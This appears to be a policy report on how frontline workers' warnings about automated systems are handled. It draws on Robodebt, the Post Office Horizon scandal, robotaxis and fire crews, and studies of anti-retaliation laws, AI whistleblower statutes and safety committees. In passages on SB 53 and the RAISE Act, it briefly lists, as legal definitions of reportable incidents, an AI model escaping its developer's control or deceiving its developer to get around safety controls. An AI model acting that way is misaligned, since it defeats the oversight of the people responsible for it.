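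A lawsuit finally forced the government to act. In February 2019 a recipient challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers thought she had a good chance of winning and suggested getting senior legal advice on the whole scheme. In September the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. On 19 November, between three and four years after Taylor first spoke up, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion.

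The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" on new programmes, and better ways for managers to review and answer staff feedback. The Australian Public Service Commission added that staff should be able to raise a concern outside their usual reporting line. Another route would have helped Taylor in 2016, when her warnings went through her own managers, but it would have helped less in 2017, when the secretary and the minister both knew of staff concerns and neither stopped the scheme.

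Officials have faced limited consequences. The taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code 97 times, but only the four still working for the government could receive a penalty. The union's national secretary complained in The New Daily (2024) of "no meaningful consequences for those at the top". In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had acted corruptly, but it did not refer them to prosecutors because their key admissions could not be used as evidence in court.

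### Horizon

The Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches around 1999. Subpostmasters ran most of those branches, usually as self-employed contractors, and the Post Office expected them to cover any missing money themselves. If Horizon overstated how much cash a branch should hold, the subpostmaster appeared to have lost or stolen the difference.

Complaints about Horizon began almost as soon as its first version was in place, according to the *Introduction* to the first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report. They continued and grew louder under the later online version, and members of Parliament took them up. The Post Office kept denying that Horizon sometimes produced false data.

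Reporting a fault was dangerous for subpostmasters in a way it was not for Taylor, because the shortfall that suggested a software error could also be used as evidence of a crime. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. That figure does not separate those who had complained about Horizon from those who had not, so it doesn't measure how often complaining led to prosecution. According to the inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), the harm ranged from liability for small sums to wrongful imprisonment.

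A subpostmaster accused of theft had an obvious motive to blame the Horizon computer system, so any single complaint was easy to dismiss. Similar complaints from many unconnected branches would have been much harder to dismiss, but individual subpostmasters could not see each other's complaints. Campaigners formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance in 2009, and by 2016 it was ready to sue the Post Office. In December 2019, about 20 years after the first complaints, the High Court ruled that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause shortfalls.

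The government set up an inquiry in September 2020 and made it statutory in June 2021, which gave its chair the power to compel witnesses and documents (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). The inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty, as Payne (2025) reported in *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. The chair was satisfied that both senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*.

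The current chair of the Post Office (2025) has admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters". In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office has since reported more than £1.2 billion in payments to 9,100 people. No one at the Post Office had been charged when Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that police were still waiting for the rest of the inquiry's findings before recommending charges.

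### What carries over to AI

AI models fail differently from the systems in these two cases. Anyone with a calculator and a set of payslips could show that Robodebt's averaging was wrong. Horizon's bugs were harder to find, but engineers could in principle trace them to specific code. When an AI model gives a wrong answer, even its developer may be unable to explain why, and the same input may not produce the same error again. A worker who reports such an error could find it harder to convince anyone that it was more than a one-off.

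How the organisations treated people who contradicted the computer is more relevant, because it didn't depend on how the software was written. Both assumed that the system was right and left other people to disprove it, often without the records they needed. The whistleblower's complaint that staff could not check results against existing evidence is especially worrying in the case of AI, because independent records seem to have helped the Allegheny workers recognise wrong scores.

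Most managers have now seen a chatbot make things up, though, so they may be more willing to believe that an AI system has made a mistake than the Post Office was to believe that its accounting system had. That scepticism may not extend to AI that employers buy as a reliable professional tool, such as the sepsis alert that Adam Hart's charge nurse told him to follow.

### Robotaxis in San Francisco

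Cruise and Waymo were running driverless cars in San Francisco, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulated their passenger services. The city's firefighters did not work for either company or use its cars, so their own employer could not fix the problem and could only press the companies and the state.

San Francisco warned the CPUC about driverless cars before the commission ruled on Cruise's expansion, according to the city's request for a rehearing (San Francisco, 2023). People had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and the end of December 2022. That December, Cruise asked the CPUC for permission to expand its paid driverless service across the city, with no limits on hours or fleet size. The city objected in January 2023 and asked for gradual expansion that depended on performance. It described one Cruise car that had blocked a fire department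 vehicle on its way to a major fire, and another that had run over a hose in use at a fire. A car that drives over a full hose can burst it and cut off the water, and an empty hose can catch in a wheel and sweep firefighters off their feet.

In May 2023 the CPUC published a draft decision that accepted such incidents were hazardous but recommended approval without changes. The city then submitted 18 written reports from firefighters describing interference with their work. The CPUC postponed its vote twice while it sought better data from the companies, according to ABC7 News' *Robotaxis may start charging fares 24/7 in San Francisco*. It held a public meeting with emergency services on 7 August.

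By that meeting the fire department had 55 written reports describing cars that blocked fire stations, obstructed engines on their way to emergencies, and drove into emergency scenes. The city had also logged almost 600 incidents of all kinds between June 2022 and June 2023. The City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) called this "likely a fraction of actual incidents" and noted that the companies did not disclose their own counts of incidents that impeded emergency crews.

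Cruise told the meeting that it had needed to retrieve cars 177 times, and that these cases took an average of 14 minutes to resolve. The companies had defined a retrieval themselves, and their definition left out cars that Cruise moved remotely. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, later described the problem as a 15-minute traffic delay set against a "massive" public benefit. But the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, had testified that a fire can double in size in one minute, and that some cars had interfered for 30 minutes. Her deputy added that firefighters had to phone the companies or speak to remote staff through a car window, and that most firefighters do not carry phones on emergency calls.

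On 10 August the CPUC approved both companies' applications by three votes to one. Driverless cars were already on the streets. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), both companies could already carry passengers at any hour, and the main change was that they could now charge for all of those rides. The city complained that the CPUC had not required the companies to reduce interference with emergency crews, or even to track and report it. This is one party's account of the dispute, but the city also quoted the CPUC as being "concerned about potential risks, known and unknown".

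A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire department vehicle responding to an emergency with its lights and sirens on. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the permits for the cars themselves, had Cruise halve its fleet while the department investigated. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

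The firefighters had warned about blocked engines and damaged hoses, but Cruise was suspended after an injury to a pedestrian and the company's account of it. Cruise's collapse therefore does not show that the firefighters had predicted it. Firefighters had also complained about Waymo, which kept operating.

California later addressed the complaint about phones in a 2024 law. From July 2026, operators must run a dedicated emergency line, fit each driverless car with a two-way voice link, and direct cars away from an area when emergency officials tell them to. Directing cars away could help most, because a firefighter still has to stop and talk to use a voice link.

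### How the cases compare

| | Robodebt | Horizon | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the warning early and correct? | Correct, and made before the online system launched | Correct, and made almost from the start | Made before the vote, and correct about interference |
| Did anyone record it? | Yes, but ministerial briefings in 2016 left it out | Yes, in complaints over many years | Yes, in written reports and public testimony |
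| Did it reach someone with authority? | Not at first, but the secretary and minister heard in 2017 | Yes, the Post Office itself | Yes, the state regulator |
| Did the warner suffer for it? | The department publicly dismissed the whistleblower's claims, and some staff later gave evidence anonymously | Many subpostmasters faced prosecution over the shortfalls | No known punishment |

In all three cases, somebody with the power to act eventually received a correct warning, so better reporting would not have been enough. Accepting the warning would have forced executives at the Department of Human Services and the Post Office to give up promised savings or admit that courts had convicted people on unreliable evidence.

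The CPUC had less obvious reason to resist. According to the city, it checked the applications against minimum requirements it had set earlier and did not ask whether the new incidents had made those requirements inadequate. If the CPUC had agreed in advance to pause expansion after a certain number of blocked fire engines, the firefighters' reports would have counted without the firefighters having to win the argument again. The gradual approvals the city requested might have worked this way.

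Fear of punishment only partly explains why staff didn't get the changes they wanted. It may have kept other Robodebt staff quiet, since some workers were still giving their accounts anonymously years later (Johnson, 2023, *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*). But Taylor put her name to her warning and the fire chief testified in public, and neither got the change they wanted. The subpostmasters needed protection most, though a ban on retaliation might not have stopped a prosecution for theft.

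### Warnings that proved wrong

These cases cannot show how often staff warnings are right. Inquiries follow disasters and look for people who saw them coming. Suppose staff at 100 organisations object to a new system, and the staff at ten of them are right. If only those ten systems end in scandal, inquiries will examine ten warnings and find every one correct. The other 90 warnings will leave little trace, because the employer carries on and the objectors get used to the system or leave.

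The evidence within each case has a similar problem. The Royal Commission did not assume that the staff who testified about Robodebt were typical of their colleagues. Staff who had thought the scheme reasonable had little reason to come forward once it had become a national scandal.

As a hypothetical example of a mistaken objection, a worker might have opposed the risk score in the child-protection experiment mentioned earlier for fear that it would worsen racial disparities, when it actually reduced them.

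The San Francisco evidence is less affected by hindsight, because firefighters wrote their reports before anyone knew what would happen to Cruise. The reports show that the cars interfered with emergency work, but not that they made the city more dangerous overall, since nobody files a report when a robotaxi avoids a crash that a human driver would have caused. The city itself accepted that driverless cars may avoid some dangerous human behaviour. If the cars prevented enough crashes, the city could have been wrong to oppose expansion even if the firefighters were right about every incident.

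An employer has reason to check staff warnings even if it doubts that most of them are right. Checking a sample of averaged debts by hand would have cost far less than repaying 381,000 people. The department had already done such a check in 2014, and the results supported the concerns Taylor later raised.

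## Legal protection for workers who report hazards

San Francisco's firefighters could criticise Cruise without risking their jobs, because Cruise didn't employ them. A nurse or warehouse worker who reports a hazard usually has to criticise their own employer, who can discipline them, cut their hours or fire them. Laws against retaliation aim to prevent this. Economists have found that such laws can make workplaces safer, but their evidence concerns physical injuries, and nobody appears to have measured how the laws affect hazards from AI.

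A law protecting workers who report hazards must specify which reports it covers, who may receive them, who must prove the employer's motive, how long there is to file a retaliation claim, and what the worker can win. Suppose a manager fires a warehouse worker a week after she complains that the automated forklifts brake late. The law protects her only if it covers that complaint and the person she made it to. The manager will probably claim that he fired her for something else, so the outcome may depend heavily on who has to prove his motive. If she can win only a few months' pay, the law may do little to deter him.

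### Section 11(c)

The main US federal protection for workers who report safety hazards is section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, also investigates retaliation complaints under this section.

Section 11(c) protects many kinds of speech. *Stand Up Without Fear*, a legal guide for workers (Tulli, Rosenthal and Rabinowitz, 2020), lists complaints to OSHA or a supervisor, requests for safety information, injury reports, and conversations with colleagues or union officials. In limited circumstances, the section also protects workers who refuse dangerous work. The ban on retaliation applies to any "person", not just the employer, so an agency worker may be able to bring a complaint against both the agency and the warehouse where she works.

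The forklift complaint would count because the forklifts endanger workers. Adam Hart's objection to the sepsis protocol probably would not, because the danger was to a patient. Section 11(c) also covers only employees, mostly in the private sector, so it excludes drivers who work as independent contractors and generally excludes local government staff such as the call workers in Allegheny County.

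To win, a worker has to show that she did something the Act protects, that her employer knew about it, that the employer then punished her, and that the protected activity was the motive. She has 30 days from the retaliation to file a complaint. Tulli and colleagues warn that finding a lawyer, or even working out what happened, may take longer than that, and they advise workers to file first and correct the details later.

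She can't sue the employer herself under section 11(c). Only the Secretary of Labor can, and OSHA's whistleblower staff is too small to investigate every claim thoroughly. She also has no right under section 11(c) to return to work while she waits for a decision. If the government does sue, a court can order the employer to rehire her and pay her lost wages, and courts have sometimes added punitive damages. But breaking section 11(c) carries no fine, so the employer may pay nothing if the government doesn't sue.

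Workers can sometimes get around these limits. The National Labor Relations Act, which covers collective action, may also protect two or more employees who complain together. If an employer punishes someone for reporting an injury, OSHA can sometimes use its record-keeping rules against the employer even after the 30 days have passed.

### When courts banned retaliatory firing

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason or none, a rule known as at-will employment. State courts gradually made an exception for workers who were following public policy or refusing to violate it. The exception began in California in 1959, for workers who refused to commit perjury. Later cases extended it to workers who claimed compensation for an injury (1973) and to whistleblowers (1981). Only California had the exception in 1970, but 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990.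 Workers could bring these cases themselves and win punitive damages with no upper limit.

Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, used the exception's gradual spread to measure its effect on injuries. According to their 2022 working paper, they counted, for each state and year, the inspections that OSHA made after an accident had killed a worker or put at least three in hospital, and divided the count by the size of the workforce. They then compared how this rate changed in states that had adopted the exception with how it changed over the same period in states that had not.

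Adopting the exception reduced injury rates by 11 to 13 per cent. Most of the fall came by the year after adoption, and the lower rates lasted at least five years. The estimate depends somewhat on which other factors the researchers adjusted for, and the lowest figure from the OSHA data is about 9 per cent. A separate count of workplace deaths gave similar results.

There are good reasons to think the exception caused the fall. Injury rates in the adopting states had not already been falling faster than elsewhere, and the exception had no detectable effect on deaths outside work. Judges can set a precedent only when a suitable case reaches them, so the timing of adoption probably depended more on chance than on a state's politics or economy. In theory, the exception could have increased injuries by making it safer to claim compensation, which would give workers less reason to be careful,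 but other effects outweighed any such increase.

Johnson and colleagues also estimated how much of the national fall in workplace deaths the exception explains. The death rate fell from 7.5 to 4.4 per 100,000 workers between 1980 and 1994, a drop of 41 per cent. Over the same years, the share of workers in states with the exception rose from 39 to 84 per cent. If the exception lowers the death rate by 12.4 per cent, extending it to another 45 per cent of the workforce lowers the national rate by about 5.6 per cent, roughly 14 per cent of the fall.

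State legislatures also passed laws against retaliation, but these had less effect. In the simplest comparison, whistleblower statutes reduced injuries by about 8 per cent, but this result was less stable under other methods. Statutes that protected compensation claims had no measurable effect. Most statutes let workers recover only what they had lost, and the few that added punitive damages reduced injuries more.

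This is a bad sign for section 11(c), which carries no fine and gives workers no right to sue. The study can't show what section 11(c) achieved, because it applied in every state, leaving none for comparison. But employers could already face a complaint under section 11(c) when state courts adopted the exception, and injuries still fell, so section 11(c) had evidently left a lot of room for improvement.

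The exception also worked better where workers had a union. In the simplest comparison, injuries fell by 20 per cent at unionised workplaces and by about 12 per cent elsewhere, though the second figure could be due to chance. With more adjustments, the effect at non-union workplaces almost disappeared. Johnson and colleagues suggest that union members are more likely to know about a new right and to have help using it. Union membership has fallen since the 1980s, so the same protection might reduce injuries by less today.

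The result is also harder to apply to AI because the exception protected workers who filed compensation claims as well as whistleblowers, and the study measured the combined effect. A compensation claim can raise an employer's insurance premium even if nobody reports the hazard that caused the injury. When an AI system harms a patient or a benefit claimant, no worker files a compensation claim, so a ban on retaliation might put less pressure on the employer.

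The exception seems to have cost employers little. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it had no effect on employment or productivity.

### When workers became afraid to complain

A later study looked at what happened when complaining to OSHA became more dangerous. Between 2008 and 2013, the US government introduced Secure Communities, a programme under which local police shared arrested people's fingerprints with immigration authorities. The programme gave workers who were undocumented, or who lived with someone who was, more reason to avoid any contact with officials, though it did not change anyone's right to complain.

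In 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials called construction workers at an air base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to a mandatory safety meeting, then arrested the undocumented workers who came. Afterwards, complaints to OSHA fell sharply at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers but hardly changed at those with few.

*When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021) found that Secure Communities reduced safety complaints and increased injuries at workplaces with Hispanic workers. Their 2020 draft, *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, estimated that complaints fell by at least 18 per cent and injuries rose by 16 to 30 per cent for an entirely Hispanic workforce, relative to one with no Hispanic workers. Few workforces are at either extreme, so the effect at a typical workplace would have been much smaller.

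The programme began around the time of a severe recession, which could also have changed how often people complained or got hurt. The estimates held up when the researchers adjusted for how badly the recession had affected each area. They also found no sign that employers had replaced Hispanic workers with less experienced ones, which could itself have raised injuries. OSHA inspectors found more violations at workplaces with more Hispanic workers after the programme began, which suggests employers had become less careful.

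At workplaces with a union, Secure Communities had no such effect on complaints or injuries. Grittner and Johnson think this is because unions help workers complain anonymously. Confined Space's *Immigration Enforcement Undermines Worker Health and Safety* (2025), an article by the head of a workers' safety group, concludes that the solution is more unions, though anonymous complaints might also help workers without one.

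The study also shows why employers and regulators should be careful about treating a lack of complaints as good news. Across industries and counties, injury rates rose with the share of Hispanic workers, while complaint rates fell. Anyone who relied on complaints to find dangerous workplaces would have paid too little attention to some of the worst ones. A hospital group that counts staff reports about an AI tool could make the same mistake if agency nurses on short contracts are more afraid to report than permanent staff.

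Documented's *One Year After Trump Vowed to Make America Great Again* (2026) quotes a warning that immigrant workers may still be afraid to speak up about unsafe conditions, especially after a year of more aggressive immigration enforcement.

### Protection from lawsuits

A company can also punish a critic by suing. Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to defend, so the threat alone may silence the critic. Lawyers call such a suit a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP. In 2026, Michigan became the 39th US state to enact a law meant to discourage these suits, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *Michigan is 39th State to Enact Anti-SLAPP Law* (2026).

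*Safe to Talk, Safe to Work* (Bozos, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared sites belonging to the same company in states with and without these laws. After a state adopted one, injuries at the company's sites there fell relative to its other sites, and stronger laws had larger effects. Comparing sites within a company helps rule out the explanation that safer companies happened to operate in those states. The reductions were also larger in industries where workers change jobs more easily and in communities where a bad reputation does a company more harm.

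Anti-SLAPP laws protect customers, journalists and neighbours as well as staff, so employees may not account for all of the laws' effect. But there is some evidence that employees do speak more freely. *Freedom of Speech and Employee Disclosure* (2024) examined employees' reviews of their employers. Reviews protected by anti-SLAPP laws were more negative, were more likely to discuss safety, and corresponded more closely to actual safety violations.

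### Deterrence and detection

The obvious benefit of protecting workers is that they report hazards the employer or an inspector would otherwise have missed. OSHA inspected fewer than 1 per cent of the eight million workplaces it regulated in 2016, so it needs help deciding where to look. Worker complaints led to 19 per cent of its inspections between 2006 and 2016.

Protection can also lead an employer to remove a hazard before anyone reports it. Suppose a machine guard costs $20,000, and a report that it is missing would cost the employer $100,000 in fines and disruption. If the employer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a report, leaving the guard off has an expected cost of $10,000, so doing nothing is cheaper. If protection raises the chance to 30 per cent, the expected cost rises to $30,000, and buying the guard is cheaper. A count of reports would miss this benefit because the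 hazard is removed without one.

The studies suggest that employers behave this way. Johnson and colleagues examined routine inspections, which OSHA schedules by industry and location rather than in response to a complaint. Outside construction, the violations that inspectors found were 13.5 per cent less serious after a state adopted the exception, according to the analysis with the most adjustments. The simplest analysis showed no clear change. Grittner and Johnson found that violations and injuries both rose when immigration enforcement discouraged complaints.

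Deterrence should work best on AI hazards that the employer already knows about and controls. A warehouse manager who sets a punishing pace in the scheduling software can slow it down, and may do so if a complaint would bring an inspector. Deterrence should work much less well on a fault the employer hasn't noticed, such as a small bias in a benefits tool. It also requires that a report have consequences for the employer. If no rule limits how many false alarms a sepsis alert may produce, a hospital has little to fear from a nurse who reports them, even if the nurse is fully protected from retaliation.

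### Which workers the AI laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best-known law protecting AI whistleblowers. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest models reach. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) limits the new whistleblower protection to an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This excludes nurses, drivers, and most of a frontier developer's own staff.

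The dangers covered are also very different from those that most frontline workers see. A covered employee can report a violation of the Act's safety rules, or a substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. A sepsis alert that harmed patients one at a time, in different hospitals, would not qualify, no matter how many it harmed.

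For the few people it covers, SB 53 is much stronger than section 11(c). They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

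SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else. That law protects employees who report suspected violations of law, so a California nurse could use it if her hospital's use of AI broke a rule. The law would help her less if the system were dangerous but legal.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the US Senate, would cover many more people. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. They could report a violation of federal law connected with the "development, deployment, or use" of AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Because the bill covers the use of AI, a nurse at a hospital that bought its software could qualify, and so could a delivery driver who works as a contractor.

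Senator Chuck Grassley's office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* presents the bill mainly as a response to AI companies that allegedly use severance and confidentiality agreements to silence staff, and reports that 22 groups back it. But the bill is not law. The official record shows that senators introduced it on 15 May 2025 and referred it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

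| | Section 11(c) | SB 53 | Proposed federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the worker must prove | The report motivated the punishment | The report contributed to the punishment | The same as SB 53 |
| What the employer must then prove | Nothing further by law | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway | The same as SB 53 |
| Time limit | 30 days | None in the Act itself | 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor |
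| Who can go to court | The Secretary of Labor | The employee | The employee, if there is no final decision after 180 days |
| Main remedies | Rehiring and back pay | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees | Rehiring, double back pay and compensation |

The bill borrows its 90-day limit and its rules on proof from an existing law that protects aviation workers. It would also stop employers from using contracts to waive these rights or to force workers into private arbitration.

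The bill protects reports to a supervisor, but in Hart's case a court would still have to decide whether danger to one patient, or to a hospital's dialysis patients, is a danger to public health. Drivers might have a different problem, because the bill excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it and gives a map navigation system as an example. An employer could argue that its route-planning software falls under this exclusion.

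Workers in the European Union may already have broader protection. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive, which each country puts into effect through its own law, protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff. They can report inside the organisation or go directly to a public authority. If a worker shows in court that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds for its actions.

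The AI Act places duties on deployers as well as developers, so a nurse could report her own hospital. But she would need reasonable grounds to believe someone had breached the Act, and a tool can be dangerous without breaching it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI systems used to manage workers. A delay would leave frontline workers with fewer breaches to report in the meantime.

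New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section. The first version would have protected employees and contractors of AI developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Lawmakers removed that section, and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, said existing state labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct. If Bores is right, frontline workers lost little, since the section was for developers' staff and would not have covered a nurse employed by a hospital.

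### Where frontline workers can report an AI incident

Besides legal protection, workers need somebody to report hazards to. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require frontier developers to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". Developers in California have 15 days to notify the Office of Emergency Services. In New York they will have 72 hours to notify a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also has broad powers to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both states require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

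Both laws also give the public a way to report incidents, so a nurse or driver could file a report without going through an employer. But under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the office "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review reports from the public. California's law uses the same wording. An official could therefore leave a nurse's report unread without breaking either law.

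The nurse would also struggle to find an incident that qualifies. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model that leads to injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes injury or death, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's list for developers is the same. If a patient dies because a hospital chatbot recommended the wrong dose, the death involves no theft of the model and probably no loss of control.

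These laws do not cover many workplace systems. A sepsis model or a warehouse scheduler may use far less computing power than the threshold. When a workplace tool runs on a frontier model, the company that trained the model has the reporting duty, not the hospital or warehouse that uses the tool.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to what frontline workers need. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which can include a single death or serious injury, to national authorities. A deployer that identifies such an incident must inform the provider and the authorities. A worker's report to a manager could therefore reach a regulator, provided the manager recognises it as a serious incident. For AI in medical devices, the Act leaves most incident reporting to the existing rules on devices. Article 85 also lets anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has breached the Act complain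 directly to the market surveillance authority.

None of these US measures clearly protects a worker who reports a fault directly to an outside developer. SB 53 covers reports to public authorities and to people inside the frontier developer. The Senate bill would cover reports to public authorities, Congress, and people inside the worker's own company. A hospital could therefore discipline a nurse for sending the vendor an example of a dangerous alert, even though the vendor may be the only organisation that can correct the software. She might have to rely on another law to defend herself.

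When a frontier developer releases a new model, California and New York require it to publish a way for people to contact it. Neither state requires the developer to reply.

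## Joint safety committees of workers and managers

A joint safety committee is a standing body of worker and management members that inspects the workplace, discusses hazards and recommends changes. A nurse who reports a dangerous alert on her own has to find someone with authority, persuade them and hope for an answer. A committee can make this easier. Its members can also compare workers' complaints, which the British subpostmasters could not do when Horizon first went wrong.

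*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports that 117 countries had laws on joint safety committees by 2015. The evidence on whether these committees work concerns physical safety, mostly in factories, not AI. It suggests that an active committee makes a workplace slightly safer, but many committees do very little.

### The working cycle

Bangladesh's rules, as Boudreau describes them, require a factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee of 6 to 12 members, half of them workers and half managers. The factory's union chooses the worker members. If there is no union, another body of workers and managers chooses them. (The ILO recommends, in non-binding guidance, that workers elect their own representatives.) Management appoints the president, and the worker members appoint the vice-president.

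At least once a quarter, the committee must meet, keep minutes and assess the factory's risks. It also investigates accidents, runs fire drills and recommends improvements. The employer has to train the members and give them time for this work during their shifts.

The rules for handling a committee's recommendations vary by country. Ontario's Occupational Health and Safety Act gives an employer 21 days to respond in writing, with a timetable for the changes it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others. If an employer ignores its committee, the members may be able to go to a government inspector, as they can in Bangladesh.

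Suppose a warehouse worker tells a committee member that the automated forklifts brake late. The member watches the forklifts and asks other drivers and packers what they have seen. The committee then recommends a lower speed limit, and the employer either adopts it or explains why not. If the explanation is poor, the worker members can take the matter and their notes to the inspector.

The committee usually can't set the speed limit itself. Boden, Hall and colleagues interviewed committee members at 13 manufacturing firms in Massachusetts for *The Impact of Health and Safety Committees* (1984). At nine of the firms, at least one member said the committee had no formal powers and could only make recommendations. The powers members named included controlling a safety budget, ordering tests for workplace health hazards and hiring consultants.

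### A trial in 84 garment factories

The best evidence comes from Boudreau's randomised trial in Bangladesh. In 2013 the Rana Plaza garment factory collapsed there, killing 1,134 workers. The government made committees compulsory that July, but factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and did little to enforce them.

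Clothing companies that bought from the factories had more influence. Twenty-nine of them, including Walmart, Target and Gap, had formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, and a factory that failed to meet its requirements could lose orders from all 29. The Alliance planned to enforce the committee law in stages, and Boudreau arranged for the first factories to be chosen at random.

The trial ran in 2017 and 2018 and covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. Boudreau assigned 41 to the programme and 43 to a waitlist. The Alliance gave two worker members and two managers from each committee two days of training. Each committee then wrote a schedule of everything the law required it to do. For six months, the factory had to send the Alliance evidence within two or three days of each activity. The Alliance checked by email, phone and site visits, and a factory that repeatedly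 sent nothing risked suspension.

The trial tested the effect of strengthening existing committees. Factories could take part only after the Alliance had verified that they had a committee, so nearly all had one at the start, at least on paper. But one committee in ten had never met, and only 15 per cent had ever assessed the factory's risks. One consisted entirely of managers. At the next visit, its factory gave the researchers the names of some supposed worker members, but the committee had not changed. In a tenth of the factories, at least one worker member said managers had offered bribes or tried to block the committee's work.

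### Three measures of safety

A safety committee is supposed to prevent injuries and to make workers more willing to report them, so the number of reported injuries could rise after a good committee is set up. Boudreau therefore used three measures that depend on reporting to different degrees.

The first measure was an index of safety conditions and awareness. A trained assessor walked the production floor with a checklist, looking for hazards such as missing machine guards. The index also covered progress on building repairs and what workers and managers knew about safety and the committee. The second measure was the number of people who visited the factory's clinic, according to the clinic log. The third was the official injury register that the factory keeps for the government.

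| Measure | How much it depends on reporting | Result after about five months |
|---|---|---|
| Index of safety conditions and awareness (80 factories) | Least | Up 0.16 standard deviations |
| Daily visits to the clinic (62 factories) | Somewhat | Down 15 to 16 per cent |
| Injuries in the official register (66 factories) | Most | Up 25 per cent, but this could be chance |

A standard deviation measures how widely factories differ. Boudreau put each part of the index on that scale and took a weighted average. If scores on one part follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.16 standard deviations moves an average factory from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. This is a small improvement. Compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations. (Boudreau's 2023 draft gave slightly lower figures, 0.15 for safety and 0.20 for compliance, which other writers may still quote.)

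Workers in the programme's factories were 9 to 18 per cent more likely to be using properly guarded machines and wearing the protective equipment their tasks required. These precautions matter because more than 60 per cent of the injuries in the registers were to hands and fingers. Few checklist items showed a clear difference on their own, but the programme's factories did better on nearly all of them.

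In a factory with 1,000 workers, the fall in clinic visits would mean about 9 visitors a day instead of 11. This result is weaker than the one for the index because not every factory kept usable logs, and a difference this large would arise by chance 6 to 10 per cent of the time if the programme had no effect.

Stronger committees did not speed up building repairs. Many of the remaining repairs were expensive, and five months may have been too short to secure the money for them. The trial also cannot show whether committees prevent disasters like Rana Plaza, because deaths and severe injuries were too rare to study.

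### Why recorded injuries can rise when a workplace gets safer

Suppose 100 workers in a factory get hurt in a year and 40 of them report it. The factory then strengthens its committee, which prevents 20 injuries and persuades more injured workers to report. If 60 per cent of the 80 who are now hurt do so, the factory records 48 injuries, a fifth more than before, even though a fifth fewer workers were hurt.

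Something like this may have happened in Bangladesh. The rise in registered injuries came from minor ones, which workers can most easily leave unreported, while registered major injuries fell slightly. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Workers in the programme's factories were 75 per cent more likely to report an accident to the researchers, even though fewer people were visiting the clinics.

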